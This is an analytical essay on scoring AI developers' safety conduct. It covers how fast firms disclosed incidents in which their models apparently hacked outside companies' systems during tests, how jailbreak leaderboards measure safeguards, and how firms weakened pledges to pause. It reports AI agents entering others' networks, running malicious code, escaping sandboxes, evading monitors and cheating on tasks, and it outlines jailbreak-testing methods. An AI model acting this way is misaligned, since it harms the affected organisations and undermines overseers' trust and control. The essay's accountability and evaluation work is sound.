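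Irregular gave the same reason for its own silence. When Martin asked whether any other clients had had the problem, a spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and the company couldn't "go into further details." Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Irregular may have owed its client confidentiality, which would be a better excuse, but it would make Google responsible for the next six weeks of silence.

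Irregular's founder has also argued that the incidents were hard to spot. The news site CTech reported that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's numbers are consistent with this, at 6 of 141,006 runs. Rarity can explain why the companies took months to discover the incidents, but not why one of them waited seven weeks after hearing about its own.

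Protecting victims can justify a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the victims. If a victim's database is still open, announcing that a model got into it invites others to try. Anthropic told the victims three days before it published, left out their names and held back most of the transcripts. It published before it had reached the third victim, which carries some risk, but waiting for a victim that nobody can reach would delay an announcement forever. The problem is worse when readers could identify a victim from the description alone, but a company could still say that an incident had happened and describe it later.

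#### Google's argument about severity

Google said the incident wasn't serious enough to disclose. Senjo reports that the company pointed to the lack of damage and compared the process to a bug bounty. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three companies and stopped once it recognised that it was in the wrong systems.

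If this is accurate, Google's incident was milder than Anthropic's two worst, and its model behaved better at the end. It most resembles Anthropic's third incident, in which the model also stopped by itself. Anthropic disclosed that one within a week, but in the same post as the two worse incidents, so it might not have published the third alone.

The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because these three companies hadn't asked anyone to look for flaws. Google could still have done what a good bounty hunter does and promptly told them how Gemini got in. If it did, publishing the date would make its case much stronger.

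The developer also judges severity itself, using evidence that only it and its supplier hold. Outsiders can't check Google's claim that Gemini took nothing, though it may well be right. Anthropic's July and September accounts show how much a company's understanding of the damage can change in six weeks.

#### What if no law requires disclosure?

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure. Legally, this is probably correct. California's statute requires reports only to the state, and an incident that hurt nobody and took no data is far below its threshold. New York's law wasn't in force. The EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it asks for a private report to the AI Office, and it is debatable whether it applies to pre-release tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic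 have signed the Code, while Meta refused.

The lack of a legal duty explains why Google was free to stay silent, but a tradeoff excuse must also identify something worthwhile that the silence achieved. Anthropic and OpenAI were in much the same legal position and published within about a week. A company might also worry that an admission would help someone sue or prosecute it. Martin says that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer questions about possible legal action and contact with the police. That worry is understandable, but no company is likely to publicly give it as a reason for staying silent.

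### How much can one case say about a company?

Google was slower than the other three companies by far more than the uncertainty about the dates. Even if Irregular told Google on the last day of July, Google took more than four times the longest time Meta could have taken. The other three cannot be ranked, because OpenAI took six days, Anthropic took six or seven, and Meta could have been faster or slower than both.

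Some of the gap may be due to circumstances. Anthropic went first, without a reporter asking and before its victims had noticed anything, so it had the most to lose by speaking. Once it had named Irregular, reporters began to ask about Irregular's other clients, and OpenAI and Meta could expect their cases to come out anyway. They also had less to fear, because readers would see their incidents as part of a wider problem. The day before OpenAI published on 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute had also told it about separate incidents in the institute's own tests, and the institute was publishing its own account. OpenAI announced both cases in one post, so its six-day delay may partly reflect the institute's timetable.

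These pressures do little to excuse Google's later disclosure, since it learned of its incident at about the same time and was just as exposed to reporters' questions. If anything, its announcement was easier to make, because three competitors had gone first and its incident was, by its account, less serious.

Google's figure of about seven weeks also makes the company look too prompt, because it disclosed only after a newspaper asked and nobody knows how long it would have waited otherwise. As with unfixed flaws, a scorecard can record only that Google had not disclosed after about seven weeks. The same rule would have to apply to every firm, including Meta. It is unclear whether Meta volunteered the information, since Martin writes that the company "confirmed" its incident, while ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) says it "disclosed" it.

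A company can also be quick in one case and slow in another. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, which held only aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies. The public learned about it in late September from Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, who had just spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ABC News, Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. It isn't clear when OpenAI discovered the breach, so it may have acted quickly once it knew. But a scorecard that used only this case could have put OpenAI among the slowest firms, even though the Irregular case alone would have put it among the fastest.

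There are too few incidents to rank companies by their average disclosure time, so a scorecard could instead record whether each company met a deadline in each case. Reasonable deadlines are 3 days for telling victims, which Anthropic has shown is possible, and 15 days for telling the public, since California already expects a report to the state within 15 days. The companies that issue security certificates for websites work to a similar public deadline, about two weeks after someone first reports a problem. Anthropic met the public deadline in its first three incidents, as did OpenAI and Meta in theirs, and Google missed it. Anthropic's fourth incident is undecided because disclosure could have taken from 9 to 39 days. A company that doesn't publish the date it learned of an incident should get no credit for meeting the deadline, because otherwise companies could improve their scores by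 leaving out dates.

### What should count as an incident?

Comparing disclosure speeds assumes that people agree on what an incident is. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included getting past guardrails, escaping from sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave. Some attempts had failed, and most episodes had so far caused no known harm.

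If every one of these counted as an incident, no company could investigate and announce tens of thousands of them within 15 days each, and readers could hardly find the serious ones. The company that tested its models the most would look the worst. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't solve any other way. In 100,000 such runs, that rate would produce 1,500 incidents, all of them in a test that Anthropic set up to find this behaviour.

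Under California's definition, however, probably none of the incidents described here would be reportable. The same company could have a perfect record or a terrible one depending on the definition.

Even with careful definitions, a vulnerability can be counted as an incident. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes a flaw in Gemini's voice assistant as an "AI Incident" because researchers had demonstrated an attack that could lead to serious harm, although Google had since patched the flaw. An AI system wrote that explanation, so it isn't an official OECD position. A scorecard that followed this reasoning would count every demonstrated jailbreak twice, once under time to fix and once under disclosure delay.

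A better threshold would depend on whether the model affected someone outside the developer's own tests. An incident would be reportable if an AI system did any of the following without permission:

- entered an account, network or computer belonging to someone else
- exposed, copied, changed or deleted someone else's data
- contributed to a death, an injury or serious physical damage.

Applied to the episodes of 2026, this gives mostly clear answers.

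| Episode | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini guesses passwords and gets into a company's network | Yes | It entered without permission, even if it took nothing |
| Claude's malicious package runs on 15 outside systems | Yes | It ran code on other people's computers and used stolen credentials |
| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Yes | The data was not personal, but the agent had no right to enter |
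| OpenAI agents post 53 images from ChatGPT users online | Yes | They exposed other people's data |
| OpenAI agents read public information on US government websites | No | Anyone may read it |
| Agents apparently from OpenAI try to hack a US Education Department website and fail | No | Nobody got in, so this is a near miss |
| Claude Opus 5.5 tries to escape a sandbox in a test of that behaviour | No | It affected nobody outside the test |
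| Researchers demonstrate the Gemini notification flaw | No | Time to fix covers it |

This threshold removes the low-severity excuse because it doesn't depend on how much damage the model did. Whether Gemini entered three companies' systems is a question of fact, and Google agrees that it did. Those companies can also check their own logs, at least if somebody tells them to. The drawback is that some trivial events become reportable, such as an agent logging in to a stranger's account with a leaked password and leaving immediately. The burden is small, because a paragraph would be enough to disclose an event like that.

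Some cases are still hard to classify. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside internet services. The institute considered both actions unsanctioned, but probably only the first counts as using someone else's account without permission. A scorecard would need someone other than the developer to decide such cases, as it would for the severity of jailbreaks.

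Near misses also matter. A model that escapes a sealed test and touches nothing outside it has harmed nobody, but the next escape might cause harm. Companies could publish the number of near misses every few months, along with the number of test runs, so that those that test more don't look worse. These counts shouldn't affect the score for disclosure delay, because that would give companies another reason not to look for near misses.

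The last choice is how to count related events. Anthropic described six runs as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same organisation. The UK institute counted 19 separate events in its tests, and Irregular treats the breaches at all four developers as one issue. For disclosure delay, the most useful unit is one victim and one cause, because developers have to tell each victim separately. By that count, Google had three incidents in May, and a scorecard would need the date Google told each victim, but Google has not published any of these dates.

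## Can the strength of safeguards be compared fairly?

Time to fix and disclosure delay matter only after something goes wrong. Until then, the public depends on a model's safeguards, which the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A scorecard could measure how hard each firm's safeguards are to break. But stricter safeguards cost money and block more harmless requests, so a firm whose model is easy to jailbreak can say it chose a cheaper, more useful model.

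*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

The strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on the developer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every model it tested, but that the time this took rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering investment. A firm with weak safeguards therefore can't easily blame the kind of model it has built, but it can still say that better safeguards weren't worth the cost.

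### Four developers, one set of attacks

One way to test that excuse is to check whether competitors already accept the trade-off. In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues attacked the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with the same jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They did this work for FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs.

The team built 1,500 attacks out of 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack with every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down in three stages, separately for each model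 and domain:

1. Try the attack on 8 requests and keep it if at least half succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests and again keep it if at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72, and call it a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful information. When people reviewed 600 answers, they found that the checks had counted about 2% of the failures as successes and missed about 24% of the real successes. The counts below are therefore more likely too low than too high.

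| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok, even though the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted all 1,500, so the result doesn't depend on a single release.

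The team screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting but ran Grok and Gemini at their highest. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so this difference put the two models that did best at a disadvantage.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok is what the team spent on random attacks against it, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who works through the random attacks one at a time, tries each on 8 requests, and tests only the promising ones on about 100. The attacker stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is roughly:

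price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

For example, if an attempt costs 5 cents, each attack takes 20 attempts on average and one attack in 50 works, the attacker should expect to spend $50. The team raises the estimate when the successful attacks closely resemble each other, because one cluster of jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number scattered about. Its estimates by domain were:

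| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such attacks would. An attacker would then expect to try more than 300 before finding one that works, if one exists. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than any one model. Twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled the bound.

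In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. These figures come from different methods. With the second method alone, breaking Fable 5 with a chemical request would cost at least 139 times as much as breaking Grok and at least 46 times as much as Gemini. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the paper reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. These slips don't change the order of the models, which stayed the same however the team varied its assumptions.

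### A floor that competitors already meet

FAR.AI turned the test into the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a minimum based on what peer developers already do. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard requires only protection that known defences can provide, and more than one leading developer already uses such defences. They include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its reasoning or internal activity for signs of harmful output.

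Anthropic and OpenAI each resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, so a competitor can't say that this level of protection is impossible. By contrast, no single company had reached the peer ceiling for safety frameworks.

Google and xAI had also protected their models much better in biology than in the other domains. When the team sent the technical requests without any jailbreak, checks outside the model blocked 97% of the biological ones for Gemini and 81% for Grok. They blocked none of the explosives or cyber requests for either model. With expert-chosen attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, but it stayed level or rose in the other four domains.

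Firms can defend putting biology first, since a biological weapon could kill the most people. Once a firm has built safeguards for biology, though, that priority is a weaker excuse for leaving other domains unprotected. The excuse is strongest for cyber, where security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask questions an attacker might also ask, and weaker for chemical weapons, since few people have a good reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent.

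Lack of time is another possible excuse. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet the standard by adopting published defences, but they note that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences that July. A new company could reasonably ask for time to catch up, though it should need less than the first companies did. Google and xAI, however, had a year to respond to their competitors.

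#### What the floor leaves out

The standard covers only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to a model's answers. Adaptive attacks cost more but work better against strong defences. A model that meets the standard may therefore still be breakable, as Amazon's researchers showed in June with an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. It cites research suggesting that more capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, but that evidence is indirect.

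A peer floor also depends on how strong the peers' safeguards are. If every developer neglected some kind of attack, a standard built from existing defences wouldn't require protection against it. An earlier benchmark has a similar limitation. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a system seems no riskier than a reference group of accessible models, not that it is free of risk.

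FAR.AI didn't test harmless requests, which is the most important gap when judging the tradeoff excuse. A model that refused everything would have tied for first place. This matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic's outer checks blocked all the plain harmful requests, and its filters were also known to block innocent biology questions. OpenAI's result is harder to dismiss this way. Its outer checks blocked fewer than a fifth of the plain requests about chemical weapons, nuclear material and explosives, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all the rest. But that doesn't show how many harmless questions the model refuses.

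### Is Google's reply a tradeoff excuse?

WIRED covered the tests in *It’s Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models* (2026). Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the magazine that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security" because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. xAI didn't respond to WIRED.

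Shah objected to the test's validity, meaning whether it measures what matters. Google would be making a tradeoff excuse if it said that it tolerates some jailbreaks so that Gemini can answer more legitimate questions or cost less to run. An objection to validity is more useful to a scorecard's makers because they can answer it with a better test, while no test can settle which of two goals a firm should prefer.

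The first part of the objection is correct, and FAR.AI agrees with it. Its announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The point about severity is partly right. Timm and colleagues chose realistic requests over worst cases, and the experts who reviewed the chemical and explosives requests disagreed about how harmful some of them were. Under the 75% rule, an attack can also fail on 18 of the 72 requests in a domain and still count as universal. Only six of the technical chemical requests concern chemical warfare agents, so an attack could fail on all six and still count. Readers can't tell from Gemini's total how many of its jailbreaks unlocked the most dangerous material.

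However, severity can't explain the difference between the companies, because every model faced the same attacks and requests. Google could also check its own claim by grading the jailbreaks in the unredacted report that FAR.AI gave the leading developers before publication, and it could publish how many were severe. It may soon have an industry scale for this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, had proposed one with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft.

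Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told WIRED that the question is why some companies use the available defences and others don't. In its answer, Google disputed the size of the problem but didn't say why Gemini lacked protection that two competitors had.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

All four developers have released new models since July, so the July results may no longer describe what their customers use. More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the security startup publishes its tests of new models. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. For three models that it reported on in November 2026, the results were:

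| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Google still trails OpenAI here, but these percentages don't show whether it has narrowed the gap since FAR.AI's test, because Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards after about 12 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra's after about 50.

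People who can adapt their attacks also find large differences between models. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Poor results in the table's last column may be the hardest to excuse. The column shows how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. A strict filter can annoy legitimate customers, but hardly any customer wants an agent that fakes its work, so a developer can say that cheating is difficult to train away but not that it serves a competing goal.

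Other rankings put the firms in a different order. Grok 4.7 came third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, behind two Claude models. 0DIN, which tests models against known exploits, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable, with 36% of probes succeeding, compared with 34% for Grok 4.20. These rankings cover different model versions from the ones FAR.AI tested, so they don't contradict its results, but a firm can still choose the ranking that makes it look best.

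Results also depend on the type of attack tested. Cisco (2026) compared attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The difference in success rates ranged from 35 percentage points in one direction, for Amazon's Nova Lite, to 55 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI's attacks used one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so they don't show how well a model would resist a determined person in a long exchange. A scorecard should include both kinds of attack and give the exact version and date for each model.

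### Scoring refusals and answers together

A second design addresses the gap in FAR.AI's test by also counting harmless requests. XSTest, an earlier set of 450 prompts, does this by pairing harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the set is now saturated, so it no longer separates the leading models well.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a newer version, called the Safety Index, on 1 December. It is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's index. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. Each model's score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

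Four invented models show how this works. Suppose that refusals get two thirds of the weight and answers get one third.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 95% | 95 | 95 |
| Leaky | 50% | 90% | 63 | 61 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 | 0 |

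If only refusals counted, the model that refuses everything would come first with a perfect 100. The weighted mean puts it 28 points behind the careful model but still ahead of the leaky one, even though it is useless. A geometric mean gives it zero, because one of its two rates is zero. The more weight an ordinary mean puts on refusals, the higher a useless model scores, so the case for using a geometric mean or setting a minimum for harmless answers is strongest when a scorecard gives refusals the most weight.

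The two rates test the tradeoff excuse better than the combined score does. The careful model refuses more harmful requests and also answers more harmless ones, so the leaky model's developer cannot excuse the extra misuse as a tradeoff for helpfulness. If the leaky model answered 99% of harmless requests, the tradeoff would be real, and readers could decide whether four more answers in every hundred were worth the extra misuse.

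For this reason a scorecard should always publish both rates. Scale Labs does something similar with FORTRESS, a version of which feeds into the Safety Index. FORTRESS gives each model one score for producing harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. But it ranks models by the first score and puts the second in parentheses, so an overcautious model can still rank first.

#### Which harms and which models?

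Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as help with chemical weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes a poor score harder to excuse, because no developer says it wants to help people make chemical weapons. But it also makes the index narrow, so a firm could get an excellent score while its model manipulates users.

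The company also chose the harms with help from industry partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, which develop models themselves. This is a conflict of interest, but a mild one because the harms are so uncontroversial.

Developers that publish their weights have a better objection, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with any filters in place, but runs open models on its own machines without them. This is realistic, but it puts open models at a disadvantage that their developers can't remove. Davies reports that open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports that they also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents. As with time to fix, a scorecard could distinguish the effects of openness from those of neglect by also testing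 open models through their developers' own services.

### Cost, delay and legitimate experts

A firm would still have some good excuses under a scorecard that used both designs. FAR.AI measured what an attacker would pay to break a model, but didn't measure what a developer would pay to prevent it. Good filters are getting cheaper, as the second version of Anthropic's classifiers showed, but a small company might still have to choose between paying for a second layer of monitoring and paying staff to answer vulnerability reports.

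Safeguards can also slow a model down. A filter that checks an answer before the user sees it has to hold back some of the text. Someone waiting for a long report wouldn't notice, but a half-second pause can spoil a voice conversation or a tool that completes code as a programmer types. Neither scorecard measures this delay. A developer that blames it for weak safeguards should publish the figure, and would still have to explain why its products that can tolerate the delay lack the filters too.

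The needs of legitimate experts are the hardest to weigh. A toxicologist, a mining engineer and a security tester all ask questions that would alarm most people. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests warned that questions about chemistry and explosives can have innocent uses when the asker doesn't state a purpose. A test's harmless requests can miss this problem if they only sound dangerous, because a good filter can allow those and still block a toxicologist's real work.

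A fairer test would use questions from working specialists' own jobs and report how many each model answers. A firm that can show it refuses fewer of these questions than its competitors has a real excuse for a somewhat higher jailbreak rate. Developers could also verify specialists and give them a version with looser filters. That would reduce the conflict for people at universities and large companies. But an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a stolen account would give an attacker the same access.

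## Can a firm be held to its own promises?

A developer with weak safeguards can say that better ones would cost too much or get in the way of legitimate experts. That excuse is much less convincing if the developer has already promised the better safeguards.

Suppose a firm promises to publish a system card, or safety report, on the day it releases each model, and then releases a model without one. The firm can't excuse this by saying it cares more about speed than documentation, because it weighed the two by its own priorities when it made the promise. It may have misjudged how much work the report would take, which is a failure, or never have meant the promise, which is worse. Its only good defence is that something important changed after it promised.

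A promise also meets most of the conditions for a hard-to-excuse metric. By making one, a firm says that it has the goal and implies that it can afford the cost and control the result, so nobody has to find a competitor that already does the same thing.

### Which promises can outsiders check?

Some promises are much easier to check than others. The examples below come from the commitments companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit and from four firms' policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Meta's framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it.

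| Promise | Firm | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before a summit in early 2025 | Seoul signatories | Yes, by comparing two dates |
| Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Anthropic | Yes, by counting the months |
| Test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment | Google DeepMind | Yes, if Google publishes the date of the test |
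| Publish a description of how its models should behave | Meta | Yes, but it can't be late, because Meta set no date |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant new risks | Anthropic | No, because only Anthropic knows when the 30 days begin |
| Hold back a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" its risks | OpenAI | No, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient |

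A scorecard should rely mainly on promises that set a date or can be checked with a yes-or-no question. If the firm decides whether a promise has come due, it can break the promise without anyone else knowing.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

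Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met this deadline easily because they already had frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. All three had promised something they had already done or nearly done, so keeping the promise is weak evidence of their reliability.

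METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists the signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

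The December count doesn't show which of the twelve companies were on time. A scorecard would need the date of each firm's first framework and should make some allowance for late signatories. Officials last added names to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, which left any company that had just joined very little time to publish a framework.

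That could excuse a missed deadline in early 2025, but not the lack of a framework more than a year later. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still hadn't published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either, but they never signed, so they broke no promise. Among the firms without frameworks, the institute's reviewers even gave slightly higher scores to those that had signed commitments of this kind, so Mistral and Z.ai got some credit for a promise they hadn't kept.

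#### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Showing that a firm is late is harder when its promise has no date. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. The activist group PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter. Google had released the model in March and published the first model card for it in April.

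Google had promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, but the promise set no deadline. The lawmakers' reading, that a report is due when the model is released, is the natural one, since people need a safety report most when they are deciding whether to use a new model. But a firm could reply that a report published a few weeks later still keeps the promise, or that an early version labeled "experimental" doesn't count as a release.

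A better promise would tie the report to an event, such as the first day the public can use the model. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it.

### The weakened pledges to pause

Promises to stop development are much harder to keep than promises to publish reports. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The firms' own documents largely support this, but some of the pledges were originally much firmer than others.

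| Firm | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards for the next level of capability aren't ready (2023) | Delay if it has a clear lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safeguards (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above "medium" risk (2023) | Release more capable models with sufficient safeguards, and perhaps adjust these if a rival releases a similar model without them (April 2025) |
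| Google DeepMind | A response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold (version 2.0) | The passage on responses no longer mentions a hold (April 2026) |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if it can't mitigate a critical risk (July 2025) | The same sentence without "stop development" (April 2026) |

Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. It argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had been slow to act, and that one company can't provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors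 are blazing ahead."

Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require a pause. Because this is a statement of attitude, an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

OpenAI presented its revision as streamlining its risk levels into two clear thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The comparison with the old "medium" limit exaggerates the change a little, because that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's own conditions for any adjustment also require it to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm.

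Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about rivals, writing that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It may also count a release as less risky if similar models with few safeguards are already available. In version 2.0 of its policy, the company wrote only that a hold was possible, so it broke no firm promise by later removing those words.

In July 2025, Meta promised to "stop development and implement" a list of measures. The new version drops the promise to stop development but leaves the rest of the sentence the same, so the change is easy to miss. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", and in one respect it is. The thresholds now depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is an easier condition to meet than the old one, that it would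 "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

#### How good is the argument about rivals?

Anthropic knew in 2023 that a pause by one firm could do little good, or even some harm, if less careful firms took the lead. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy had an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but say the company let people believe the pledge was binding. The argument about rivals is therefore a better reason for not making an unconditional pledge than for withdrawing one.

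The argument also applies only to promises that put a firm at a competitive disadvantage when it keeps them. Anthropic can publish a risk report on time, and Google can publish a model card on the day of a release, without giving any competitor a lead.

OpenAI has since paused some training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, without waiting for its rivals. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy had committed it to a pause at that threshold, and that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns.

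OpenAI seems to have kept its promise here, though a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a year-long one. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was long enough, because OpenAI decides when its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had described the framework as so vague about the required level of assurance that it "isn't much of a commitment."

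### Does the metric punish firms that promise more?

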